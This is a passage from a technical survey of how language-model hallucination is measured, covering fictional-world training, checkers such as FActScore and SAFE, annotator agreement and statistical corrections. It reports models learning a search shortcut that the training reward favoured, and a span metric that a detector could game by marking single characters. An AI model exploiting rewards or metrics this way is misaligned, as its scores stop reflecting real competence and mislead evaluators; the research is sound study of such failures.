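4. A program compared the answer with the key and computed an F1 score as the reward.
5. The training procedure adjusted the model to make its better-rewarded attempts more likely.

After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on articles about a fictional world, its F1 on HotpotQA rose from 44.2 to 64.1, averaged over two training runs. HotpotQA asks about real people and places, so the model can't have learned the answers from the fictional articles. It also did about as well in a new fictional world of the same size as in the one it had trained on.

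Part of the gain may come from learning to use the search tool. Llama-3.2-3B scored 16.8 on HotpotQA before training and 55.8 after, and it seems unlikely that better reasoning alone explains so large an increase. Even so, the skill of knowing when and how to search carried over to real text.

Kabra and colleagues also trained the same model on an equal number of real questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. The table gives F1 scores from one training run of each kind, so the HotpotQA score after fictional training differs slightly from the average above.

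| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | FRAMES | SynthWorlds, real names | SynthWorlds, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.2 | 16.2 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Trained on fictional worlds | 62.2 | 34.9 | 40.3 | 41.8 |
| Trained on real questions | 74.1 | 30.7 | 43.2 | 33.8 |

Training on real questions gave better results on HotpotQA, as expected, since some of those questions come from HotpotQA itself. Kabra and colleagues report that fictional training does better on FRAMES and both versions of SynthWorlds, which are built from more recent versions of Wikipedia and Wikidata. For this model, most of that advantage comes from the SynthWorlds version with invented names. On the other two benchmarks, which use real names, the averages are nearly equal, at 37.6 after fictional training and 37.0 after real training.

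The table also shows a reversed ranking. The model trained on fiction beats the one trained on real questions by 8 points on SynthWorlds with invented names, but trails it by 12 on HotpotQA. An evaluator choosing between them with an invented corpus would therefore pick the wrong model for HotpotQA, though the right one for FRAMES. Training on real questions left the model about 9 points better with real names than with invented ones, while training on fiction removed the difference. Rankings from invented corpora are thus most doubtful when the systems differ in how much they rely on what they already know.

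### A shortcut that the records rewarded

Training on templates can also give models habits that work poorly on real text. In a further experiment with two 3-billion-parameter models, Kabra and colleagues added questions that described people by their attributes, such as a date of birth or a hobby. Models trained on these questions improved less on real benchmarks than models trained only on chains of relationships, even though the added questions look harder.

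Attributes such as birth dates made searching too easy. If a question asks for the employer of the friend born on 4 May 1931, a model can paste the whole question into the search box, and the date will probably bring up the article on that friend, Ilse Marant. The model then gets the reward without breaking the question into steps. The trained models kept pasting in whole questions when given real ones, which seldom contain such a rare detail.

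One test question asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The model trained with attributes searched for the entire question, tried several near-identical versions and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", a song by the performer himself. The model trained on relationships first identified the performer as Julian Lennon, then searched for McCartney's song for him and correctly answered "Hey Jude". Checking answers against a key can't reveal the first model's shortcut in the fictional world, because the shortcut produces correct answers there. Finding it requires reading the searches or testing the model on questions where the shortcut fails.

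### Training against hallucination

PhantomEnvironments measures correct answers rather than hallucination. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, SynTra, that aimed at hallucination directly. The invented material was a list of random names, from which the model had to give, for example, the first five that begin with E. Any name not on the list is a fabrication, and a program can spot it at once.

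The team used two models with 13 billion parameters, Orca and Vicuna. They left the models unchanged and trained only an addition to the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. They also trained on ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages, aiming to keep the original answers, so that the models would not pick up irrelevant quirks of the name lists.

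They then tested the models on answering search queries, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients. Averaged over the three tasks, the share of outputs with hallucinations fell from 25.8 to 18.3 per cent for Orca and from 35.9 to 33.4 per cent for Vicuna. GPT-4 judged whether each output contained a hallucination, because an invented detail in a long text is hard to detect with simple rules.

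The results behind these averages varied a lot. Most of Orca's improvement came from the clinical reports, where the rate fell from 47.0 to 28.6 per cent. Vicuna hallucinated slightly more in its meeting summaries, at 33.3 per cent instead of 31.4. Retraining the whole model on the name lists alone increased hallucination, and Vicuna's average rose to 58.2 per cent. Jones and colleagues therefore showed that training on an invented task can reduce fabrication in real ones, but can also increase it even as the model improves at the invented task.

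### Is success on invented documents necessary?

Roig says that success on RIKER, the test based on invented leases and staff records, is necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents. He reasons that a system that can't extract known facts from synthetic documents will fail on real ones.

He also acknowledges a "reality gap" between simulated and real data. According to work he cites, the gap is more than technical, because simulating a domain requires real data about it, which the simulation was supposed to replace. To make Marant's obituary realistic, for example, an author would have to learn how often real obituaries omit an employer or get a date wrong, by checking them against reliable records.

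The Warsaw results support the second half of Roig's claim, that success isn't sufficient. Scores there were high on synthetic questions but much lower on the students' questions about the same documents. An invented corpus changes the documents as well. Roig found that rankings held across four invented corpora generated from different random seeds, but all four came from the same generator, so this doesn't show that the rankings would hold on real documents.

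The first half of the claim is more doubtful, because prior knowledge can help a model with real text. After training on real questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.8 on SynthWorlds with invented names and 43.2 on the same articles with real names. With a pass mark of 40, it would fail with the invented names but pass with the real ones, so the claim is false as a strict rule about correct answers.

Results on invented corpora are more likely to carry over to real ones for reading than for searching. In the SynthWorlds experiments, models that received all the articles they needed did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. RIKER's experiments put the whole corpus in the prompt, so failures there can't come from a retriever that mishandles unfamiliar names. A low score would then be a reasonable warning about real documents of similar length and difficulty, although it could still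 have a harmless cause, such as an answer format that users of the real system would never ask for.

Whether results carry over also depends on whether success means a correct answer or a faithful one. If a real document states that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel was born in Portsmouth, a model can correctly answer a question about his birthplace without reading it. That doesn't show that the model can extract facts from documents, and the same model may fail if a document contradicts what it remembers. Failure on invented documents is therefore a better predictor of unfaithful answers than of wrong ones, since a model that extracts facts poorly may still answer correctly from memory when the documents are real.

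Because all of SynthWorlds' questions have answers, it can't show whether RIKER's fabrication rates carry over to real corpora. A model might fabricate less about a real person because it knows more, or it might more readily fill gaps in the documents from memory. An evaluator could test this by removing the article that contains the answer, and any other passage that gives it, from both versions of the corpus and counting how often the model still answers. With the real names, some of those answers would be true, so the evaluator would have to count true but unsupported answers separately from false ones.

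## Retrieved sources in place of records

Real documents come without a fact base. Evaluators can substitute an existing structured record about a real person, such as a Wikipedia infobox or an entry in the public database Wikidata, but these records omit a great deal and don't show what is missing. Evaluators therefore more often search documents for evidence on each claim. They can verify or refute many more claims this way, but when the search misses the right passage, a correct claim looks like a hallucination.

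### What an infobox leaves out

WikiBio, the collection of real biographies that SynthBio imitates, pairs infoboxes with text from the same Wikipedia articles. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra and colleagues had three people judge each pair. By majority vote, 62 per cent of the texts contained information that a reader could not infer from the infobox. The figure is rough, because the judges often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer (Fleiss' kappa of 0.30).

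The infobox for the drummer Michael Dahlquist, for example, lists his dates, birthplace and occupation but not his band, the Seattle group Silkworm, which appears in the accompanying text. The infobox also gives his musical genre as "Male", so real records contain errors as well as gaps.

Scores such as BLEU compare a description only with a reference text, here the Wikipedia biography, and give misleading results for pairs like this. Dhingra and colleagues proposed PARENT, a score that uses the infobox as well as the text. They compared the two on three made-up descriptions that differ only in their endings.

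| Ending of the description | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU prefers the only false description because its wording is closest to the reference. PARENT ranks it last. To compute precision, PARENT takes every sequence *g* of one to four words in the generated text. A sequence that occurs in the reference gets full credit. Any other sequence gets partial credit *w*(*g*), which in the simplest version is the share of its words that appear in the infobox. For sequences of a given length,

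precision = Σ [*p*(*g*) + (1 − *p*(*g*))·*w*(*g*)]·*n*(*g*) / Σ *n*(*g*)

where *n*(*g*) is how often the sequence occurs in the generated text and *p*(*g*) is the share of those occurrences that the reference matches. "From Seattle" isn't in the reference, but one of its two words is in the infobox, so it gets half credit. "Grateful Dead" gets none.

PARENT's average correlation with human preferences was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for BLEU. In comparisons of two individual texts, however, it agreed with people only about 60 per cent of the time, so it is better at ranking systems than at judging a particular biography. It also gives full credit for "Silkworm", on the assumption that a system would be unlikely to produce that name unless it was in the infobox. That assumption was sensible in 2019, but a current language model may have learned about the band from its training data, and PARENT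 would then reward a claim that the infobox doesn't support.

### Asking only about recorded facts

A test can avoid the gaps by asking only about facts that the record contains. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Wikidata, a knowledge graph, which stores facts in the form subject, relation, object. Its program picks a random entity and three of its relations, then asks a model for an overview of about 200 words that includes them. For Robin Williams (1951–2014), it asks for his occupation, place of birth and children. A first filter compares the answer with a description of the entity to catch answers about the wrong thing. A second check looks for each of the three facts.

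Among 25 models, GPT-5 had the lowest rate of wrong facts at the second stage, 23.9 per cent. This rate counts omitted facts as wrong, so it is not quite a hallucination rate. The second check also ignores everything in the overview except the three requested facts, so a model could invent a prize for Williams without affecting its score. In the terms used earlier for Marant's biography, the check measures coverage rather than claim precision. It agreed with human judgement on 87.7 per cent of facts, and its disagreement rate of about 12 per cent is about half of GPT-5's error rate.

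To judge the invented prize as well, an evaluator needs a rule for facts that Wikidata lacks. The closed-world assumption would make them all false, including Dahlquist's membership of Silkworm. The local closed-world assumption is more cautious. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build such databases, defines it for one subject and one property at a time: if the database has at least one value, it has all of them. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) writes the rule as

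complete(*s*, *r*) if and only if there is some *o* with *r*(*s*, *o*)

where *s* is the subject, *r* the relation and *o* a recorded value. Dahlquist's infobox lists one occupation, so the claim that he was also a lawyer is false. It has no entry for bands, so the claim about Silkworm is undetermined, which is fairer than calling it false.

The rule works well for properties with a single value, such as a birthplace, but less well for lists. *Machine Knowledge* mentions studies that found only some of a person's children in a database, although the assumption held in most cases. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) notes that databases sometimes list only a film's main actors, so the rule would treat the other actors as not having appeared in it. An evaluator can require more than one recorded value before treating a list as complete, or choose a different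 rule for each property. For example, if no record lists someone as president of a country, they almost certainly never were. But even a well-chosen rule leaves the claim about Silkworm undetermined, and an evaluator needs a document that mentions the band to settle it.

### From claim to passage to verdict

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for checking long texts against documents. They asked models for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into claims and looked for support in Wikipedia. If *A* is the set of claims in a response *y*, and *C* is the chosen collection of documents, then

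*f*(*y*) = (claims in *A* that *C* supports) / (all claims in *A*)

FActScore measures claim precision against documents instead of a record. For each prompt the model answers, it takes the fraction of the response's claims that the documents support, then averages these fractions. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the documents support a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the documents don't conflict.

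One of their examples, written by the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI, is "On November 25th, 2023, Glover Teixeira became an American citizen." A checker with three verdicts would handle it as follows:

1. It splits the sentence into two claims, that Teixeira became a citizen and that he did so on that date.
2. It rewrites the second claim so that it makes sense alone: "Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023."
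3. It searches Wikipedia and finds "In November 2020, Teixeira became an American citizen."
4. It compares each claim with this passage.
5. It returns "supported" for the citizenship and "contradicted" for the date, with the passage attached so that a person can check both verdicts.

PerplexityAI also listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye. The search finds nothing this time because Wikipedia's page on Faye doesn't mention the film and its page on the film doesn't mention her. Min and colleagues have only two main verdicts, so the claim counts as "not supported", like Teixeira's date. A checker with a third verdict would return "not enough evidence" and list the pages it had searched, since they don't show whether Faye was in the film.

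SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google. As Bang and colleagues describe it, a language model checks each claim against search results. SAFE also deals with a weakness of FActScore, that a model can score well by making very few claims. If *S* claims are supported and *K* is the number of facts that a reader would want, then

recall at *K* = the smaller of *S*/*K* and 1

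F1@*K* is the F1 score computed from claim precision and this recall. A response with 40 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of 0.80. With *K* = 64, its recall is 0.63 and its F1@*K* is 0.70, but with *K* = 178, its F1@*K* is only 0.35. In the results that Bang and colleagues quote, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with the smaller *K* and 66.4 with the larger, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing *K*.

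Later systems mostly change how the claims are written. SAFE replaces pronouns with names, and a successor, VeriScore, also keeps details of time and place. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Without the date and the exclusion, a checker might compare the number with the wrong passage. TriQua stores the population as the main fact and the two conditions as separate qualifiers, so if the year is wrong, only one of the three units is marked wrong instead of the whole claim.

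*VeriFastScore* (2025) reduces computation by training a small model to extract and judge all the claims in one step. The model is trained on VeriScore's verdicts, so it can also learn VeriScore's mistakes.

### How accurate the checkers are

Min and colleagues report that their automatic version of FActScore has an error rate below 2 per cent. That figure is the gap between the estimated and human scores for a whole model, not the share of wrong verdicts, and it depends on choosing the best version of the checker for each model. No single version stayed below 2 points for all three models. The one that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. Retrieving passages clearly helped, since ChatGPT as the checker gave InstructGPT 82.1 per cent without them, when the human score was 42.5.

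In 2026, Liu and colleagues compared newer checkers' scores with the human scores for 157 of the ChatGPT biographies. TriQua's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.89 to 0.91 and differed from them by about 8 percentage points per biography. VeriScore, which leaves its claims undivided, differed by about 9, so the form of the claims seems to matter less than the effort spent on it would suggest.

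Verdicts on individual sentences are much less reliable. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on 5,020 human-labelled sentences and on two scientific datasets. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones it flags, so guessing scores 50 per cent. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, SAFE averaged 53.5 per cent, VeriScore 64.5 and the paper's own system, also called ElementCheck, 64.8. That system's best average with any model was 70.4.

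More evidence did not help by itself. The table shows what happened on the 5,020 sentences when Wang and colleagues changed only the search.

| Evidence given to GPT-4o-mini | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten search snippets | 94.5% | 16.1% |
| Twenty search snippets | 97.0% | 10.9% |
| Passages from five full web pages | 93.3% | 8.9% |
| Ten snippets, then a new search on the doubtful parts | 88.9% | 52.0% |

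Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material in the extra text interfered with the verdict. A second search aimed at the parts the first had left unresolved was far more useful.

Even the checker in the last row estimates the overall error rate better than it judges individual sentences. The published accuracies imply that about 19.5 per cent of the sentences were unsupported. The checker would flag 19.0 per cent, but nearly half of those flags would be on supported sentences, and it would miss nearly half of the unsupported ones. The totals are close because the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel. On a model that made fewer errors, false flags would outnumber misses, and the measured rate would be too high.

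Some of a checker's apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. The checker for long research reports in *DeepFact* (2026) disagreed with the labels of an existing dataset, ExpertQA, on 90 of 200 sentences. Experts re-examined 30 of the disputed sentences without knowing which verdict came from the checker, and they agreed with the checker on 28. The experts could use search engines and language models, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the checker's.

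### No passage, two passages or the wrong one

A checker that treats missing evidence as evidence of falsehood will penalise claims like the one about Faye. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a passage directly contradicted 13 of them. For another 7, annotators read the whole page and found no mention of a fact they would have expected there. Judging a claim by what the page omits applies the local closed-world assumption to prose. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) makes the same assumption about Wikipedia pages and concedes that some correct claims therefore count as unsupported.

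The third verdict avoids this but is harder to get right. On 2,468 sentences that three systems in the ElementCheck study all covered, the best balanced accuracy was 74 per cent with two verdicts and 57 per cent with three. Guessing among three verdicts would give 33 per cent. An evaluator should therefore publish the share of claims without evidence and the share that a passage contradicts as separate figures.

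Sources can also conflict. Wikipedia's article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala had a table listing one directing award for *Kick*, while the text mentioned several. ElementCheck records such conflicts internally but counts them as "not enough evidence" in its scores. A separate label would be more useful because it would show which claims need someone to decide between conflicting passages and which need a better search because no passage was found. A policy set in advance can settle routine conflicts.

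Web pages change, so the same claim can pass in March and fail in June. *VeriFact* (2025) comes with a benchmark that stores complete pages, which gives every model the same evidence. The evaluator should publish the date of such a snapshot and leave out claims about later events. The choice of collection matters too, although *FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE had very little effect on the results. The two versions' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported claims, which matter more in a hallucination test.

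When a claim identifies a person only by name, a search may return passages about someone else with the same name. Robertson and colleagues include the person's lifespan in the question to reduce this risk, and a checker can add similar details to its search query. Searching for "Ilse Marant, land surveyor, born 1931" is much less likely to return another Ilse Marant's obituary than searching for the name alone. It also helps to require that a passage match at least one of these details before counting it as evidence for or against the claim.

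A language model may have written the retrieved passage. If a model invents a medal for a real surveyor and a website publishes the text, a later search can return that text as support for the medal. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, rates the reliability of each source's domain separately from whether the source supports the claim. This should catch unreliable websites, but not a generated paragraph on a reliable one. Restricting the search to pages archived before generated text became common is safer, though it rules out recent subjects. The evaluator can instead require two sources that don't derive from each other, but checking this is slow.

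The most common mistake is probably to treat a fact as invented by the model when the search missed it. DEER gives a separate "error" label to claims whose source the checker can't open, such as one behind a paywall, but other search failures don't show up in the labels. In a case from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE marked a correct claim as unsupported because Google's short snippets didn't contain the fact. Misleading snippets can also lead SAFE to accept a false claim, as in another case where it accepted that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

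People also miss supporting passages. Annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported because his Wikipedia page didn't mention it, but the newspaper's page did. To separate such cases from hallucinations, an evaluator needs to know how often the search finds a supporting passage when one exists.

### Measuring the search on invented documents

This is retrieval recall:

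retrieval recall = claims for which the search finds a supporting passage / claims that have one

Nobody knows how many documents on the web state a given fact, so an evaluator can't calculate what share of them a search finds. In an invented corpus, the program that wrote the documents can record which ones state each fact, so the evaluator can measure the search there before using it on real documents. The evaluator generates true claims from the records, runs each through the search and compares the results with the recorded list of documents. A claim that needs two documents, such as one that combines Marant's start date in the register with her leaving date in the obituary, counts as found only if the search returns both.

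Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 true claims and the search finds the right passage for 850. The checker accepts 92 per cent of those and rejects every claim whose passage is missing. It therefore accepts 782 claims and flags 218, 150 because the search missed the passage and 68 because the checker compared the claim with the right passage and wrongly rejected it. A model that wrote only these true claims would appear to hallucinate in 21.8 per cent of them. Improving the comparison could remove at most 68 of the flags, so the evaluator should improve the search first.

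The author can use the same corpus to test for the other failures. They can add a second Ilse Marant, born in 1958, and count how often the checker uses her documents. They can add an outdated staff list to test the conflict policy. They can also remove every document that mentions Marant's employer and see whether the checker returns "not enough evidence" or accepts a passage about somebody else's job.

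Recall on invented documents won't equal recall on real ones, and may be higher or lower. Passages built from template sentences are easier to find because they resemble the claims that a program writes from the same records. Unfamiliar names can make passages harder to find, as they did in SynthWorlds. Testing on invented documents is most useful for finding faults in the search and comparing search settings. Before quoting a recall figure for a real archive, the evaluator still has to sample the claims marked "not enough evidence" and have people look by hand for passages the search missed.

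## Human judgement and estimates from a small labelled sample

When neither records nor retrieved sources show whether a claim is right, people have to judge it. An evaluator might be able to collect only a few hundred of these judgements for a corpus with a million claims. The evaluator needs instructions that lead different people to the same verdict, and a way to estimate the error rate of the whole corpus from a small sample.

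### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, wrote detailed instructions for judging whether a source supports a model's text. They call a supported text "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. An annotator answers two yes-or-no questions:

1. Is all of the information in the text interpretable? The annotator sees any earlier conversation but not the source. "She joined it in 1955" fails if nothing before it identifies "she" and "it".
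2. Does the source fully support all of the information? The annotator now sees the source and checks whether the text would be accurate with "According to the source" in front of it.

The source stays hidden at first because people readily use it to fill gaps in the summary. If they could see Ilse Marant's obituary, most readers would assume that "she" in the summary meant Marant and would not notice that the summary doesn't name her.

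A text fails the second question if even one detail is unsupported, or if its wording misleads or leaves out important context. Simple inferences are acceptable, such as working out Marant's length of service from two dates. The annotator doesn't check whether the source is right, so the test measures faithfulness rather than factuality.

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad judged the texts, five to each text. In a pilot, they had to write down their reasons, which Rashkin and colleagues used to revise the instructions. Judging a news summary took 687 seconds on average in the pilot and 264 seconds by the end. For an answer in a conversation, the time fell from 375 to 73 seconds.

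### Measuring agreement

The share of verdicts on which annotators agree can look impressive when errors are rare. If two people each reject 5 per cent of claims at random, they will still agree on 90.5 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − *D*/*E*

*D* is the share of pairs of verdicts that disagree, and *E* is the share that would disagree by chance. In this example *E* is 0.095, so annotators who agreed on 92 per cent of claims would have an alpha of only 1 − 0.08/0.095 = 0.16.

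On the question about support, Rashkin and colleagues report agreement between annotators (alpha) ranging from 0.69 for news summaries to 0.79 for conversations about Wikipedia topics. Two of the researchers then judged 50 summaries and 50 conversational answers themselves and agreed on a verdict for each. The annotators agreed less with these expert verdicts than with each other, with an alpha of 0.61 for the summaries and 0.54 for the answers.

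The experts were usually stricter than the annotators. One answer described a charitable fund that the musician John Mayer had created, but the source passage named its founder only as "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer and the experts rejected it, because the passage might have been about someone else. Annotators matched the experts on 60 per cent of judgements about whether a summary was interpretable, which gives an alpha of −0.04, no better than chance.

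Annotators can agree because they are all lenient in the same way. The invented records about Marant allow a partial check, because the correct verdicts are known. The evaluator can have the same annotators judge some claims about Marant and count how many wrong ones they accept.

The study also found that 54 per cent of the interpretable news summaries written by journalists passed the test, compared with 87 to 99 per cent of those from three models. Measuring a checker's false alarms requires sound text, so an evaluator using a real corpus can't assume that human-written text is sound.

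### Summaries on which detectors disagree

Agreement is hardest to reach on borderline cases, which Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately collected in *FaithBench*. They ran five automatic detectors on summaries by ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, and selected source passages for which the detectors often disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then labelled 750 summaries. A first version, released in October 2024, had 660 summaries.

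The annotators could label a passage of a summary as unwanted, benign or questionable. An unwanted hallucination contradicts the source or adds something that is neither supported nor true. A benign one goes beyond the source but is true or reasonable, such as an explanation of what a land surveyor does in a summary of Marant's obituary. The "questionable" label is for cases on which reasonable people might disagree. Each summary gets the worst label given to any passage in it.

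| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 66.7% | 77.3% |

GPT-4o's rate is 27 points higher under the widest definition than under the narrowest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does better than Llama 3.1 8B on the first two definitions but worse on the third, because it added a lot of benign material. Evaluators should decide before labelling whether a true but unsupported addition counts as an error. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary summaries, because the selection favoured difficult ones.

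Even the specialists found the labelling hard, and when they worked alone their agreement (alpha) was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their disagreements, alpha reached 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but only 0.582 when "questionable" was a separate category. Agreement after discussion shows that people can settle their differences, but it does not show that another group would choose the same labels.

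The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 62.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This result is poor partly because some of the tested detectors were used to choose the summaries. But AlignScore and MiniCheck, two families of detector that were not used in the selection, scored only 50 to 55 per cent, so the summaries were difficult for other detectors too. Hard cases like these are useful for testing guidelines, but an evaluator needs a random sample to estimate an error rate.

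### Where an error begins and ends

People who agree that a sentence is wrong may still disagree about which words are wrong. Suppose a summary includes the claim that Marant "joined the Trust in 1957". One annotator marks only "1957" and another marks the whole phrase. If the scoring requires identical spans, this counts as no agreement. Scoring by character overlap gives an F1 of 0.29, because the shorter span covers 4 of the 24 characters in the longer one.

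Belikova and Rykov measured how much annotators differed on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a collection of language model answers that keeps every annotator's markings. The English part has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marked spans, or about eleven per answer. The researchers treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored that person's markings against those of the others.

| What counts as the error | Exact-span F1 | Character F1 |
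|---|---|---|
| Characters that most of the other annotators marked | 0.288 | 0.653 |
| Characters that at least one of them marked | 0.071 | 0.568 |

A detector with an exact-span F1 of 0.29 would do as well as a typical person on these answers. In 22 per cent of the annotator pairs whose markings differed, one person's spans lay inside the other's, as when one marked "1957" and the other marked a longer phrase containing it.

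Belikova and Rykov propose a measure that accepts a predicted span if it lies wholly inside a marked one. Annotators score 0.750 on this measure when compared with everything the other annotators marked. The paper shows that a detector could exploit the measure by marking a single character in each error, which would score a perfect 1.000 while covering 3.1 per cent of the text it should have found. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the measure alongside one based on overlap.

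An evaluator who only wants an error rate can avoid most of this trouble by labelling claims. Both annotators would agree that the claim "Marant joined the Trust in 1957" is wrong.

### A researcher who judged his own biography

Annotators can compare a claim only with the documents they have. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, avoided this limit by asking language models for a biography of himself and marking the false statements. If a biography includes an award he never won, he knows the claim is false, whereas someone searching for the award could say only that they had found no evidence of it. The closed-world assumption nearly holds for him, as it does for Marant, even though he is a real person who may appear in the models' training data.

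Monperrus, a software researcher, reports 29 models, but his full table lists 33. Thirteen of the 33 made no false statements, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. Some models gave the wrong year for his doctorate (2007 or 2009 instead of 2008), placed him at universities where he had never worked, or invented an interest in photography.

Monperrus also tested whether a model could take over the judging. He gave five models each biography with a list of all the false statements he had found, and asked which of them the biography contained. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, with an F1 of 0.93, though it made four false statements when it wrote his biography itself. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.29. The test only requires matching text to a list, and Monperrus points out that the judge can't detect a falsehood that isn't on the list. The 0.93 therefore doesn't measure how well Gemini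 would check a new biography.

The results cover one person, who was the only judge, with one prompt and one response per model. Even careful experts make mistakes, and he reports eight false statements for GPT-4 in his text but seven in his table. He also counted errors without dividing by the number of claims, although the longest response was eight times the length of the shortest, which came from GPT-5 nano and was one of those without errors. If a response contains twenty independent claims and all are right, the model's true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Extending the method to a thousand biographies would require that many subjects willing to check their own.

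### How many claims to label

For most corpora, the simplest approach is to draw claims at random from the model's output and have people label them. If a share *h* of the claims is wrong, and the evaluator wants the estimate to fall within *d* of it with 95 per cent confidence, the number of claims required is about

*n* = 1.96² × *h*(1 − *h*) / *d*²

For an error rate of 5 per cent and a margin of 2 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or 457 claims. If five people judged each claim and each judgement took 73 seconds, as with the conversational answers above, the labelling would take about 46 hours.

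| Expected error rate | Margin (percentage points) | Claims to label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 865 |
| 5% | 2 | 457 |
| 5% | 1 | 1,825 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1,522 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus, so a sample of 457 claims works almost equally well for a corpus of ten thousand claims or ten million. How the evaluator draws the sample matters more. Claims from the same summary tend to be wrong together, because a model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong at once. If the evaluator labels all ten claims in each chosen summary and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 870 claims. Taking one or two claims from each of many summaries avoids most of this increase, but annotators then have to read more sources.

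### Correcting the flag rate

A checker can label every claim in the corpus, but its flag rate mixes real errors with false alarms. The earlier formula for the expected flag rate, solved for *h*, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests:

*h* = (flag rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose the checker had a sensitivity *s* of 0.90 and a specificity *c* of 0.92 in the rehearsal with planted errors, and it now flags 20 per cent of the claims. The estimated error rate is then 0.12/0.82 = 14.6 per cent. But if the checker catches only 60 per cent of natural errors, the same flag rate implies an error rate of 0.12/0.52 = 23.1 per cent.

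Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that act as judges and supply a confidence interval. (They define sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, so their two rates are the reverse of those used here.) If the checker has labelled *n* claims at a flag rate *f*, and the estimates of *s* and *c* come from *a* wrong claims and *b* sound ones, the variance of *h* is approximately

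[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *h*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*a* + (1 − *h*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*b*] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

With 10,000 claims and a rehearsal of 100 wrong and 100 sound ones, the estimate is 14.6 per cent, plus or minus 5.7 points, so the interval runs from about 9 to 20 per cent. It doesn't include 23.1 per cent, which would be the right answer if *s* were really 0.60. The interval allows for chance variation in the samples but not for a rehearsal that used the wrong kind of error.

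As before, nearly all of the variance comes from the uncertainty in *c*. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, about 44 would go to wrong claims and 156 to sound ones, which reduces the margin to 4.8 points. The evaluator can choose any mix with invented records, but nobody knows which real claims are wrong until someone has labelled them.

The evaluator could instead use the human labels to measure the error rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than direct measurement with the same number of labels, assuming an unlimited supply of unlabelled claims. If *s* and *c* are equal, both must exceed about 85 per cent when half of the answers are wrong. By the same formula, they must exceed about 96 per cent when only 5 per cent are wrong. None of seven judges met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two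 model responses, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the checker's flags with human labels without estimating *s* or *c*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* draws this distinction between methods that model the judge's errors and methods that treat its verdicts only as a helpful signal. If 1 stands for a wrong claim and 0 for a sound one, the estimate is

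*h* = the checker's mean on unlabelled claims + the mean of (human label − checker's label) on labelled claims

Suppose the checker flags 2,000 of 10,000 unlabelled claims. People label another 500 claims, drawn at random from the same corpus, and find that 125 are wrong. The checker flagged 75 of those 125, and also 30 of the 375 correct ones. It therefore missed 50 errors and raised 30 false alarms, so the mean difference between the human labels and the checker's flags is (50 − 30)/500 = 0.04. The estimated error rate is 0.20 + 0.04, or 24 per cent.

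A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the checker gets:

*h* = human mean + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled claims − flag rate on labelled claims)

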